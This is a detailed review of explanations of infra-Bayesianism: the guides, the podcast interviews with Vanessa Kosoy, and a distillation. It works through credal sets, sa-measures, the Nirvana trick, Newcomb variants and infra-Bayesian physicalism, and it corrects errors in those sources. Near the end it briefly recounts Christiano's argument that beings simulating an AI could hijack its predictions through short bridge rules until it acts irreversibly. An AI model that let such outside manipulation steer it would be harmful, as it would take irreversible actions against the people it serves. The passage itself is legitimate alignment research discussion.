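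### The seven conditions

In the 2020 definition, an infradistribution is a set of sa-measures that satisfies seven conditions. One is that the set must be non-empty, because otherwise there is nothing to take the minimum of.

Closure, convexity and upper completeness add members to the set without changing any lower expectation, so that equivalent sets become the same set. The first two work as they do for credal sets. Upper completeness means that adding any sa-measure to any member gives another member. On the graph, this means adding a line that stays at or above zero between f = 0 and f = 1 to a line already in the set. The sum is never below the original line, so the lowest height at each f stays the same.

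The guide gives a different and incorrect reason, that the new points have "strictly more measure and expected utility". Adding the sa-measure (−1, 1), whose line is 1 − f, to (2, 0) gives (1, 1), which has less measure than (2, 0). Its value is not always higher either, because 1 + f equals 2f when f = 1. A reader who believed the guide's reason would wonder why the theory had negative amounts.

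A few paragraphs later, however, he uses the same sa-measure correctly to explain why the definition works only for rewards between 0 and 1. At f = 1.5, the line 1 − f has a height of −0.5. Upper completeness lets us add the sa-measure any number of times, so the lower expectation is minus infinity.

Kosoy and Appel dropped signed measures in a later technical post, which came out between the first draft and the final version of "Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped". In the revised definition, upper completion only increases b, so the new pairs have the same measure and a higher value. This is closer to the explanation in "Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped", which mentions the technical post but leaves it aside as too advanced.

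One of the remaining conditions for a set to qualify is that its minimal points contain no negative amounts. Minimal points are the members that we cannot obtain by adding a non-zero sa-measure to another member. In the example, these are the two original pairs and all their mixtures. The guide's reason for the condition is that a positive measure is a rescaled probability distribution, whereas a signed measure might not be.

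Suppose we allowed a set with the lines 3f and 1.5 − 0.5f. It can satisfy all the other conditions, but a reward of 1/2 would be worth 1.25 and a reward of 1 would be worth only 1, so the agent would choose the smaller reward.

Boundedness is the only condition whose purpose adamShimi says he does not know. In its strong form, it requires the minimal points to lie within a bounded region. He correctly notes that the definition uses a weaker form, uniform continuity, meaning that a small enough change in the reward function always makes only a small change in its value. He asks the reader to accept the condition as a mathematical convenience.

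His simplification to finitely many outcomes hides what the uniform continuity condition does, because in that case the condition follows from the rest of the definition. The one-outcome graph shows why. The lower expectation is the minimum of a collection of straight lines, so it is concave, which means its graph never dips below the segment joining any two of its points. Such a function could jump only at an end of the interval. Near f = 0 it cannot jump up, because the set contains lines that start as close as we like to h(0). It cannot jump down, because it cannot go below the segment from h(0) to h(1).

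The strong form is stricter than the weak form even here. The function h(f) = √f meets the weak condition but not the strong one, because its tangent lines get steeper without limit as f approaches 0, which makes the measures in its minimal points unbounded. Kosoy and Appel impose the strong form in their post on agents because it makes the proofs easier.

Finally, normalization requires h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The set in the example satisfies this as a whole, but neither of its pairs does alone. The pair (2, 0) gives a constant reward of 1 a value of 2, and (1/2, 1/2) gives a constant reward of 0 a value of 1/2.

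### From sets to functions and back

A set of pairs determines the function h, and h also determines the set. Kosoy and Appel call this correspondence a duality. To recover the set from h, we take every line that never goes below h between f = 0 and f = 1. With more outcomes, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts. adamShimi credits Appel with this picture. He skips the proof that h determines the set, which he says is much more involved, but the picture makes the result believable.

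In the example, a line with slope 1 has height f + b. It must pass through or above the corner of h, which has height 2/3 at f = 1/3, so b must be at least 1/3. The set therefore contains the pair (1, 1/3) but not (1, 0), which is the only probability distribution on one outcome. This infradistribution contains no probability distributions, so "set of probability distributions" is a poor name for it.

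By the theorem, infradistributions correspond exactly to functions h that are concave, monotone, uniformly continuous and normalized, and that equal minus infinity for any reward function with values outside the range from 0 to 1. Monotone means that raising some rewards without lowering any never reduces the value. Monotonicity comes from the ban on negative amounts in minimal points. According to the guide, concavity needs none of the conditions, because taking a minimum already produces it.

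Concavity also distinguishes an infradistribution from an ordinary probability distribution, for which h is linear. In the Ellsberg example, the tickets on red and on black from the unknown urn are worth $40 each. Half a share in each ticket pays $50 whichever ball is drawn. A linear h must value this combination at $40, the average of the two tickets' values, but a concave h can value it at $50. An agent with a concave h may therefore gain by hedging.

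In function form, a prior over several infradistributions is the weighted average of their functions h. The guide omits this step and works with a single set throughout, so it can give readers the same misunderstanding as the opening post.

### What a belief function returns

The guide's route starts with belief functions, from the technical post on agents. A belief function takes a policy and returns a set of a-measures over the histories that could result. adamShimi found it confusing that the post leaves out how these sets relate to infradistributions, so he adds that they are infradistributions if the belief function meets certain conditions.

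This is very helpful, and correct except on normalization, which Kosoy and Appel apply to all policies together. Parfit's hitchhiker, an example from another part of the guide, shows why. A driver who is good at reading people finds someone stranded in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for payment on arrival. A hitchhiker who will refuse to pay once safe is likely to be left behind.

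Suppose, using invented numbers, that the driver rescues 90 percent of those who would pay and 10 percent of those who would not. Staying in the desert is worth 0, reaching the city and paying is worth 0.8, and reaching the city without paying is worth 1. After the rescue, the belief function returns a measure with a total of 0.9 for the policy of paying and 0.1 for refusing. The off-history value is 0 for both policies, because staying in the desert is worth 0. The policy of paying is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and refusing is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the agent pays.

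If we normalized each policy's set separately, both measures would have a total of 1. Paying would be worth 0.8 and refusing 1, so the agent would refuse. Separate normalization erases the difference between 0.9 and 0.1, which reflects how much being rescued depended on the willingness to pay. Dividing both measures by 0.9 keeps the ranking, with paying worth 0.8 and refusing about 0.11.

adamShimi uses the hitchhiker to introduce dynamic consistency, because the case had helped him see how choosing the best action at each step can lead to a worse result overall. It is a memorable story, but it could leave the impression that the problem arises only when someone predicts the agent. The coin example in the opening post has no predictor, and separate updating still spoils the plan. He refers readers to that example but calls it slightly less obvious and does not work through it.

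Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped later compares a belief function with an outcome function, which returns a single sa-measure for each policy and so represents one environment. It describes a belief function as returning something like a probability distribution over probability distributions, and an outcome function as returning something like a single distribution. It is right that one returns many members and the other only one, but a distribution over distributions gives its members weights, so they can be averaged into a single distribution. If the chance of red from the unknown urn is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, a Bayesian values the $100 bet on red at $50, whereas the set without weights gives the worst-case value of $40.

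## The podcast interviews of 2021 and 2022

On 10 March 2021, two months after adamShimi's guide, Daniel Filan released a long conversation with Kosoy on his podcast AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast. He hoped it would give people context for reading the sequence and did not mean it as a replacement. *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an event on the forum LessWrong, was scheduled to begin with half an hour for listening to the episode or reading the transcript, followed by an hour and a half of discussion. A second conversation, about a newer branch of the theory, followed on 5 April 2022.

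### The first interview

When Filan asked for a short explanation of infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy began with the problem of non-realizability and why it matters for alignment, before introducing sets and worst cases. An agent that reasons about itself, for instance, cannot contain a perfect model of itself. It might hear a prediction of its own behaviour and do the opposite.

Filan thought the theory was meant to help an agent cope with worlds outside its hypotheses and make good decisions when something predicts the agent. Kosoy replied that the second problem is a special case of the first. If part of the environment can predict the agent, the agent cannot predict that part, so none of its hypotheses describes the environment exactly.

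She introduced credal sets through a single uncertain event whose probability lies in an interval, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

Filan then asked why the agent shouldn't just put a probability distribution over the members of the set. That mixture would do well if the truth were in the set and badly if it weren't, and it wasn't obvious to him that the set could do better. Kosoy answered with the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. (She starts with the even bits fixed at 0 and switches to the odd bits halfway through, which listeners have to ignore.) Averaging over all the possibilities for the remaining bits produces a single distribution, which assigns definite probabilities to those bits. Any distribution the agent can use is also easy to compute, so a Bayesian agent is certain that the world is easy to compute, which Kosoy calls a dogmatic belief. An agent that uses a set can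 allow for the remaining bits being uncomputable.

He next asked whether the agent keeps many such sets in mind and hopes that one is right. Kosoy said that, as in Bayesianism, the agent has a prior over the sets. If the real world lies in one of them, the agent learns this and exploits it. This exchange is especially useful to readers of the opening post, which had no example of such a prior.

Later Filan asked whether the agent is basically a Bayesian about which hypothesis holds and applies the worst-case rule within each one. "Sort of," Kosoy said, and explained that averaging the worst cases gives the same value as finding the worst case in the classical mixture of the sets.

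### The missing arithmetic

The offsets come up when Filan asks how convex sets of distributions relate to the sa-measures in the posts. Kosoy explains that an agent stops hedging between branches if it updates each distribution separately. She accurately describes what b and m record, but the interview doesn't include a worked example of an update.

Kosoy's example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the expected gain is $500,000 − $50 = $499,950 for an agent that would pay and zero for one that would refuse.

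She calls this a perfect example of separate updating going wrong. We can check this when the coin has landed heads, using a set of two environments, one where Omega has predicted payment and one where it has predicted refusal. The Nirvana trick gives unlimited reward for any mismatch between Omega's prediction and the agent's action, so Murphy avoids mismatches.

| | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
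|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, after separate updating | −$100 | unlimited | −$100 |
| Refuse, after separate updating | unlimited | $0 | $0 |
| Pay, keeping off-history values | $499,950 | unlimited | $499,950 |
| Refuse, keeping off-history values | unlimited | $0 | $0 |

Separate updating makes the agent refuse to pay. Before the toss, the tails branch contributed 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 in the first environment and nothing in the second. If the agent keeps these values after the toss, it pays, as it would have planned to do beforehand.

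Filan asked whether a listener who converts to infra-Bayesianism at the age of 40 should start the minimisation at birth or at conversion. Kosoy hadn't considered this, but her first thought was that the convert should act as if they had been infra-Bayesian since birth and treat their past behaviour as a constraint. She mentioned only then, near the end of the interview, that the update rule depends on the reward function and on the agent's plan for other branches. She expected the convert to get the usual guarantees, which generally assume that the agent cannot make an irreversible mistake.

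Filan also caught a gap in one of Kosoy's spoken explanations. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the predictor, Omega, has filled the box. If Omega leaves it empty, nothing tests its forecast of what the agent would do with a full one. Kosoy suggested that occasional random slips by the agent would help. Filan objected that slips in front of an empty box test nothing. Kosoy then restated the model so that a biased coin sometimes reverses the agent's intended action, and Omega fills the box according to the result. The box is then sometimes full even when Omega has forecast that the agent will take both boxes, so the forecast is tested.

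Kosoy also described a connection with logic that the posts had barely touched. "And" intersects two sets, while "or" combines them and adds all the mixtures of their members. The usual distributive law fails in this logic. For a coin, "certainly heads or certainly tails" becomes the full interval of probabilities of heads from 0 to 1, so "fair and (certainly heads or certainly tails)" means "fair". But "fair and certainly heads" and "fair and certainly tails" are both contradictions, so joining them with "or" also gives a contradiction.

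Listeners could therefore learn what problem the theory addresses, how the prior and the sets fit together, and why updating needs an extra number. They still needed the posts for the proofs and the conditions that define an infradistribution.

### Rohin Shah's summary

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, said the first interview had finally helped him understand the sequence well enough to summarise it. His summary covers both the interview and the sequence, and it explains the offsets better than the interview does, using the opening post's example of the distributions A and B. He also suggests reading the scaled measure as how much the agent cares about a possibility, which makes it less puzzling that the amounts no longer add up to 1.

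His picture of the theory puts the worst case and the probabilities in the opposite order from Kosoy's. In his example, the even bits of a sequence come from a coin of unknown bias, and the agent knows nothing about the odd bits. The top level of his diagram has a branch for each possible setting of the odd bits, and the agent takes the worst of these. Below each branch are the possible biases of the coin, with their probabilities. Kosoy had described the theory to Filan with the prior on the outside and a worst case inside each hypothesis.

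The order doesn't affect bets on the even bits alone, but it can affect other bets. Suppose the coin is equally likely to produce ones 90 percent or 10 percent of the time, and a ticket pays 1 if an odd bit matches the even bit after it. In Shah's version, Murphy has to choose the odd bit without knowing the bias. Either choice gives the ticket a value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If each bias is a separate hypothesis, Murphy can choose 0 for the coin that favours ones and 1 for the other coin, and the ticket is worth only 0.1. If the odd bit can also depend on how the coin lands, the ticket is worth nothing.

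A reply to Shah corrected his account of what is new in infra-Bayesianism. Decision theory already used Knightian uncertainty, and the contribution was to combine it with reinforcement learning, including regret bounds, and to apply it to problems such as Newcomb's. Shah had also attributed the difficulty to agents being part of their environment. The reply pointed out that an environment can be too complex for an agent to model even if the two are cleanly separated. Kosoy had given both reasons for the difficulty in the interview, and Shah said he had left out such details to keep the story simple.

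Shah doubted that anything forces the agent to use the worst case, and thought the best case might work equally well with other suitable changes. He was right about Newcomb's problem, where an agent that assumes the best case and receives minus infinity for a mismatch behaves the same way. But the reply was that assuming the worst case provides a guarantee. If the true environment satisfies one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn those hypotheses, then in the long run it gets at least the expected reward that the hypothesis guarantees, whereas an agent that assumes the best case has no such minimum.

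He remained uneasy about how the theory treats weak suspicions. If another agent chooses the odd bits and seems slightly more likely to choose 1, a cautious person might make a small bet on 1, whereas under complete Knightian uncertainty the best choice is not to bet. Someone replied that with a credal set, and a reward proportional to money, betting either everything or nothing is always optimal, but that with a more general infradistribution an intermediate bet can be better. In the reply's example, the agent has $0.50 and can bet any amount x of it on outcome 1 at even odds. Under one a-measure, the bet's value is three times the money the agent would have after outcome 0, or 3 × (0.5 − x). Under another, it is the money the agent would have after outcome 1, or 0.5 + x. The smaller of the two values is highest at x = 0.25, where both equal 0.75. It is 0.5 if the agent bets nothing and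 0 if it bets everything.

Another reply was that the agent's prior can include one hypothesis that leaves the odd bits open and another under which some of them are predictable. The agent would then bet on them occasionally and stop if it kept losing, so it would gain a lot if the bits were predictable and lose little if they weren't. Shah said this seemed to make sense and that perhaps he hadn't internalised the learning aspect of the theory. That is understandable, since the interview contains no example of an agent that gradually learns which of its hypotheses to rely on.

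### The second interview

At the start of the 2022 episode, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asks for a reminder of the basics. This time Kosoy includes the method in her definition, mentioning credal sets, the maximin rule and an imagined adversary. It is more informative than her brief answer in 2021, but it leaves out the prior over sets.

She is also more precise about what was new. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule, expressed as partial orders over policies. Kosoy and Appel's contribution to the rule was to express it with a-measures and concave functions.

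Filan again asked what the agent would lose by averaging over the set, and gave the example of an agent that treats the odd bits as fair coin flips when only a third of them are ones. Kosoy agreed that a Bayesian has no guarantee in this case, and added that the mistake also stops the agent from learning the right rule for the even bits.

This depends on the prior. If every hypothesis uses the same fair-coin model for the odd bits, they affect all the hypotheses equally and the agent can still learn about the even bits. The agent can go wrong when hypotheses differ about both. Suppose 60 percent of the even bits are ones. Hypothesis 1 has the correct probability for the even bits and a fair-coin model for the odd bits. Hypothesis 2 has an incorrect fair-coin model for the even bits but gives each odd bit a 40 percent chance of being a one, which is closer to the truth. After 300 bits of each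 kind in the true proportions, the even bits favour hypothesis 1 by about 420 to 1, but the odd bits favour hypothesis 2 by about 1.4 million to 1. Together they favour hypothesis 2 by more than 3,000 to 1, so the agent adopts the wrong rule for the even bits. If both hypotheses left the odd bits unspecified, those bits couldn't favour either one.

### An agent that looks for itself in the world

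Most of the episode is about infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in late 2021. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a hypothesis describes what the agent will observe. The laws of physics describe particles and fields instead, so the agent also needs bridge rules, which translate the physical state of the world into observations, such as the pixels of its camera. These rules are long and complicated, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses gives a lower prior to any hypothesis that needs them.

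To show Filan what goes wrong, Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. The AI might then consider the hypothesis that a constant of physics changes whenever all its pixels are black. Described in terms of pixels, this hypothesis is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. A physicist would dismiss it immediately, because covering one camera shouldn't affect the laws of nature.

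In the physicalist theory, hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, and the agent searches for itself inside it. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. The agent knows its own source code. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares the case where its program responds to a red room by lifting the left hand with the case where it lifts the right. If the physical universe would look completely different in the two cases, then the universe is running the program with a red room as its input, which is what seeing a red room means for the agent. If the universe would look the same, the agent has no reason to think the program is running on that input. If the two cases partially overlap, the result is a probability. Kosoy calls the operation that carries out this test the bridge transform.

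The agent uses sets because it has Knightian uncertainty about what a program will output. To suppose that the output is 0, it keeps only the members of its set that give probability zero to the other output. When Filan asked whether infradistributions are just convex sets of distributions, Kosoy said that this describes only the crisp ones. The physicalist theory uses sets of measures with totals of at most 1, and a set that contains a measure also contains every smaller measure.

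One consequence is that the number of copies of an agent doesn't matter. On Kosoy's view there is no such number, and the universe either runs a program with a given input or doesn't, or does so with some probability. If two servers running the same program counted as two copies, it would be hard to say how many copies there are on one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

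A stranger consequence is the monotonicity principle, under which a physicalist agent can never prefer that fewer programs run. The agent cares only about which programs are running and what they output. It can be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe could always reveal another place where it runs.

Suppose, for example, that an agent loses 1 if a program containing a suffering person runs, and that it can switch off the only computer known to be running the program. In the worst case, the program also runs in some hidden detail of physics, so the agent loses 1 whatever it does and has no reason to switch the computer off. Now suppose instead that the agent gains 1 if a program containing a happy person runs. In the worst case, no hidden physics runs this program, so switching on a computer that runs it raises the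 agent's guaranteed gain from 0 to 1.

Filan concluded that the agent must either want both the happy and the unhappy program to run or want neither to run. The second option is not quite right, because the agent can be indifferent to whether a program runs but can't want it not to run. It may still have preferences about what programs output, and Kosoy says it could want a society, considered as one large computation, to develop in one way instead of another. She calls the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework, and says that she and Appel don't have a good understanding of how to think about it.

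At the end of the interview, Kosoy explained why bridge rules might be dangerous, using an argument from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Beings in a simpler universe could simulate our AI and give the simulation very short bridge rules. Each extra bit in a hypothesis halves its prior, so if the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the true one, the AI will consider it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The beings could then control the AI's predictions until it did something irreversible. A physicalist agent does not need bridge rules, so the simulation loses this advantage. Kosoy added that some ordinary agents might discover physicalist hypotheses themselves.

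*Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, a later conversation with Petillo, probably from the end of 2023, covers much less of the theory. Kosoy explains infra-Bayesianism through Newcomb's problem, again arguing that an agent cannot simulate its own predictor. She says she arrived at the theory by thinking about logical uncertainty and only later recognised non-realizability as the more general motivation. The interview does not mention sets or the maximin rule, so it does not misstate them, but a listener would not learn how the theory works.

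### The worst conceivable world

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable". The most common misreading of the theory is that the agent prepares for the worst world anyone could imagine. A commenter on the opening post objected that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds and die, and that he doesn't choose policies by how they perform in that case. The reply was that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses, one of which can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. The agent would learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. The reply about the meteor relied on the same prior.

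Kosoy's answers to Filan about the prior in 2021 prevent the misreading, especially when she says to take the worst case within each hypothesis and then average. Some of her other remarks could encourage it, such as "we're always planning for the worst case", which she says while explaining Newcomb's problem, and her description of infra-Bayesianism as "sort of pessimistic" when discussing games. Both remarks are accurate within one hypothesis, but a listener who remembers only them will misunderstand the theory. The short definition she gave Filan in 2022 is even more likely to mislead, because it mentions an adversary but no prior.

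The reply about strokes also assumes that the hypothesis with the upper limit has enough weight. Suppose an agent with two hypotheses can either spend an ordinary day, worth 1 without a stroke and 0 with one, or sit in a hospital waiting room, worth 0.6 without a stroke and 0.3 with one.

| | Ordinary day | Waiting room |
|---|---|---|
| A stroke has at most a 1 percent chance | 0.99 | 0.597 |
| Anything could happen | 0 | 0.3 |

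The agent spends an ordinary day only if the first hypothesis has weight above about 43 percent. If the waiting room were no help during a stroke, both options would be worth 0 under the second hypothesis, and any positive weight on the first would be enough for the agent to choose the ordinary day. So the reply works for disasters the agent cannot do anything about, but a low weight is a problem when a precaution would help.

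Experience may not correct it either. Suppose the first hypothesis starts with a weight of 10 percent, and the agent spends a day in the waiting room without having a stroke. A stroke that day would have fixed its total reward at 0.3, and the update rule raises the weight to about 27 percent. But the update also enlarges the differences between the options under the second hypothesis, and the agent stays in the waiting room. "Anything could happen" includes the possibility that a stroke was certain not to come yesterday and is certain to come today, so an uneventful day is no evidence against it. A Bayesian who initially gave 90 percent weight to a specific forecast of a stroke yesterday would have abandoned it.

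The reply is stronger when mistakes are reversible. An agent that suspects a pattern in some bits can make small bets, and a patient agent can justify testing even a hypothesis with little weight. But under some hypotheses the agent still has nothing to learn. Another reply under the opening post compares a coin whose unknown bias Murphy fixes at the start with one whose bias Murphy can change before every flip. The agent can learn to predict the first coin, but no strategy helps with the second. The person who wrote the reply called it a big unstudied problem to determine which hypotheses let an agent converge to the best behaviour.

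In the physicalist theory, the defence fails completely for the suffering program. An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis that limits the chance of a stroke, but under the bridge transform, no hypothesis can rule out that the program is running somewhere.

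## The 2022 distillation built on Newcomb's problem

On 26 May 2022, seven weeks after Filan released the second interview, Thomas Larsen published *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation: Realizability and Decision Theory*. LessWrong lists it as an 18-minute read. Larsen thought most people who tried the original sequence gave up, and he wrote for readers who did not want to begin with the mathematics. adamShimi's guide, on which he also drew, covers a-measures, seven conditions and belief functions before it reaches Newcomb's problem. Larsen needs only sets of probability distributions and the maximin rule, and he works through the problem in payoff tables.

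### Can an agent contain a model of itself?

Larsen gives two reasons why an agent's hypotheses leave out the true world. The first is that the world can be too big to model exactly, as a Minecraft world is for a human player, even though the player stands outside it. The second is that an agent inside the world would need a model of itself at least as large as itself, which he says leads to infinite regress.

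A commenter objected that the regress argument, stated this loosely, is "more naturally false than true". Quines, programs that print their own source code, contain a complete description of themselves without any regress. A description can also be much shorter than the thing it describes if that thing has regularities. The commenter sketched how to combine the two ideas by leaving a hole in the world for the agent's model, compressing everything outside the hole, and putting the compressed description inside.

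When someone asked for a formal version, the commenter offered a counting argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has 10 bits of memory and the rest of the world has 20. The memory has 1,024 possible states and the rest of the world has 1,048,576, so the agent can exactly describe at most one in 1,024 possible outside worlds. This rules out an agent that can exactly describe every possible world, but an agent that only has to describe likely worlds might manage if those worlds are regular enough to compress.

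In her interview with AXRP (2021), Kosoy repeated the argument that an agent's hypotheses must take less computation than the agent itself. Quines don't refute this, because although a program can store its own text, running that text takes as much computation as running the program. Larsen also makes Kosoy's argument, a few paragraphs after the regress, and his case would have been stronger with it alone.

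### A simplified infradistribution

The distillation's first example is a world of two bits, written 00, 01, 10 or 11. An agent gives positive probability to the first three and none to 11, which is the true world. When it sees that the first bit is 1, only 10 is left, so it wrongly becomes certain that the second bit is 0. This example shows the effect of a zero prior even more briefly than the coin with ever-longer runs.

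Larsen then supposes that the agent knows the first bit is 1 and knows nothing about the second. The correct set contains every mixture of 10 and 11, but the text mistakenly describes the distributions in which the second bit is 1, which are the mixtures of 01 and 11. A ticket that pays 1 if the first bit is 1 has a worst-case expectation of 1 under the correct set and 0 under the set in the text. His next example, an endless sequence in which every odd-numbered bit is 0, is correct.

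He calls any convex set of probability distributions an infradistribution. This definition covers only crisp infradistributions and leaves out scaling and offsets. The omission doesn't affect his Newcomb examples, because the agent chooses its whole policy before it observes anything. But without the scaling and offsets, a reader can't calculate how the agent should update.

The distillation also applies maximin to a single set and has no prior over hypotheses. One reader asked how the agent arrives at this set, since a set of all possible environments would make it behave as if it lived in the worst possible world. Larsen replied that the full theory has a prior over many hypotheses, each a set of a-measures. This is a better definition than the one in the text, but two details of the reply are misleading. He said the measures have totals of at most 1, which is true before the agent rescales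 them but not always afterwards, as the pair (2, 0) showed. He also thought the set contains almost all probability distributions, but the set for "every odd-numbered bit is 0" excludes every distribution that gives any of those bits a chance of being 1. The agent can rely on those bits only because the set excludes these distributions.

### The Nirvana trick step by step

In Larsen's version of Newcomb's problem, box A is transparent and contains $1, and box B is opaque. The agent can take box B alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Omega, a predictor that never makes mistakes, has already put $100 in box B if it predicted one-boxing, and has left the box empty otherwise.

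The maximin rule needs a set of environments. An ordinary environment responds only to the agent's actions, so it can't represent Omega, which responds to the agent's policy before the agent acts. The Nirvana trick solves this problem in four steps.

1. Write down Omega's rule, with a blank space for the agent's policy.
2. Fill in the blank with each policy the agent could have. Each choice gives an ordinary environment. Here there are two, one with $100 in box B and one with box B empty.
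3. Change the reward so that the agent gets an infinite amount, called Nirvana, whenever its action differs from the one in the written policy.
4. Apply the maximin rule to these environments.

The last two rows of the table are Larsen's. The first two show what happens if we skip the third step.

| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, ordinary rewards | 100 | 0 | 0 |
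| Two-box, ordinary rewards | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| One-box, with Nirvana | 100 | infinite | 100 |
| Two-box, with Nirvana | infinite | 1 | 1 |

With ordinary rewards, Murphy can always choose the empty box, so the agent takes both boxes to be sure of $1. With Nirvana, Murphy loses by choosing an environment in which Omega is wrong, so Murphy has to pick the full box if the agent one-boxes and the empty one if it two-boxes. The agent therefore one-boxes, because that yields $100 and two-boxing yields $1.

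Murphy must choose after the agent's policy is settled. Larsen's formula has this order, but his wording obscures it. He tells the agent to do as well as possible "in the world with the least expected utility", as if that world were the same for every policy. If Murphy chose first, the agent could do the opposite of whatever the environment predicted and collect an infinite reward.

The trick would also fail if the agent could randomise, which is one reason Kosoy and Appel allow only deterministic policies. If the agent tossed a coin to decide how many boxes to take, it would have a 50 percent chance of a mismatch in either environment. Its worst-case expected utility would then be infinite, so the maximin rule would prefer the coin to one-boxing. Larsen avoids this by assuming that the agent is a fixed function from observations to actions.

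### Two transparent boxes

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. Omega puts $100 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B if it saw that B was full. A policy therefore has to cover both an empty and a full box B. In the tables below, "two/one" means that the agent takes two boxes if B is empty and one if B is full.

Each of the four policies gives an environment, so the table has sixteen entries.

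| Agent's policy (if empty/if full) | Written policy one/one: B is full | Written policy one/two: B is empty | Written policy two/one: B is full | Written policy two/two: B is empty | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | 100 | 0 | 100 | infinite | 0 |
| one/two | infinite | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| two/one | 100 | infinite | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| two/two | infinite | infinite | infinite | 1 | 1 |

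The problem comes from the 1 in the row for two/one. In that environment, Omega has predicted two/two and left box B empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both boxes, as Omega predicted. The two policies differ only when box B is full, which never happens here, so the agent cannot contradict the prediction and reach Nirvana.

As a result, the rule ranks two/one and two/two equally, each with a guarantee of 1. Against a real Omega that is always right, two/one would earn 100 and two/two would earn 1. The rule also ranks one/one below both, although one/one would also earn 100.

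Larsen gets the tie right but makes a mistake when he explains what is wrong with it. He compares the 1 from two/two with the 100 he says one/one or one/two would earn, but the policies that earn 100 are one/one and two/one. An agent that follows one/two takes both boxes when B is full, so Omega leaves B empty, and the agent then takes only the empty box and gets 0. The mistake probably comes from Kosoy and Appel's technical post on agents, *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020), which writes each policy in the opposite order, with the action for a full box first, so the pair Larsen names is correct there.

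The table also shows the mistake about perfect prediction in adamShimi's guide. The guide treats the outcome "box B is certainly empty" as possible for the policy two/one and impossible for two/two, on the grounds that Omega will foresee two-boxing and therefore fill the box. In fact, Omega fills box B for two/one and leaves it empty for two/two. The guide's conclusion still holds, because it requires only that the outcome be possible for one of these policies and impossible for the other.

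### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

Larsen blames the failure on a violation of pseudocausality, the condition that an environment may not depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. This accurately summarizes a condition in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* on belief functions, which return the set of possible outcome distributions for each policy. Under this condition, a distribution that is possible under one policy must also be possible under any other policy that would act the same way in every situation to which the distribution gives positive probability.

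Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor violates this condition. The outcome "B is empty and the agent takes both boxes" is certain under the policy two/two. Two/one also takes both boxes when B is empty, so the condition requires the outcome to be possible under two/one too. But a perfect Omega never shows a two/one agent an empty box. The Nirvana trick can represent only problems that satisfy the condition, so it adds the missing outcome, which is the source of the 1 that causes the tie.

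Kosoy and Appel distinguish three kinds of hypothesis.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The outcomes of a set of ordinary environments, which may include Nirvana | Newcomb's problem after the Nirvana trick |
| Pseudocausal | What is left of such a hypothesis when we remove every outcome with a chance of Nirvana | Newcomb's problem as originally stated; counterfactual mugging |
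| Acausal | Any list of Nirvana-free outcomes for each policy that meets the general conditions on belief functions | Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor |

They prove that adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one and that removing it recovers the original exactly, so the trick changes only the hypothesis's form. In practice, the test for pseudocausality is whether an agent that Omega has mispredicted has some chance of reaching the situation in which it can prove Omega wrong. In ordinary Newcomb, it always reaches that situation, because it faces an opaque box whatever Omega predicted. In counterfactual mugging, it has a 50 percent chance, because a coin flip decides whether Omega asks for money.

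The distillation also leaves out a condition that limits how the agent's choices in the distant future can affect the present in any hypothesis. If Newcomb's problem is repeated, for example, Omega can require predicted one-boxing in each of the next 100 rounds before it fills today's box. It can't require this for every future round, because then a change of plan a million rounds from now could empty today's box. Kosoy and Appel need this condition to prove that a best policy exists.

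### A predictor that sometimes makes mistakes

Larsen repairs transparent Newcomb by giving Omega a small probability ε of making a mistake. Box B can then be full or empty whatever Omega predicts, so if the agent's policy differs from the one hard-coded in the environment, there is some chance that the agent will act on the difference and receive the infinite reward. An infinite reward multiplied by a positive probability is still infinite, so Murphy has to choose the environment whose hard-coded policy matches the agent's.

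The expected rewards follow from the payoffs if mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Under two/one, for example, the agent gets $100 with probability 1 − ε and $1 with probability ε.

| Policy (if empty/if full) | Guarantee | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | 100(1 − ε) | 99 | 60 |
| one/two | 101ε | 1.01 | 40.4 |
| two/one | 100 − 99ε | 99.01 | 60.4 |
| two/two | 1 + 100ε | 2 | 41 |

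Larsen concludes that two/one is best if ε is at most 0.01, but it is best for any positive ε below 99/199, or about 0.497. That upper limit comes from the comparison with two/two, which two/one beats whenever 100 − 99ε is greater than 1 + 100ε. Two/one also beats one/one for any positive ε, and one/two for any ε below 0.5. Omega therefore has to be only slightly better than a coin toss. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* also uses the limit of 0.01, in an example where the agent knows that the error is small but not how small, and says that the value "isn't that important".

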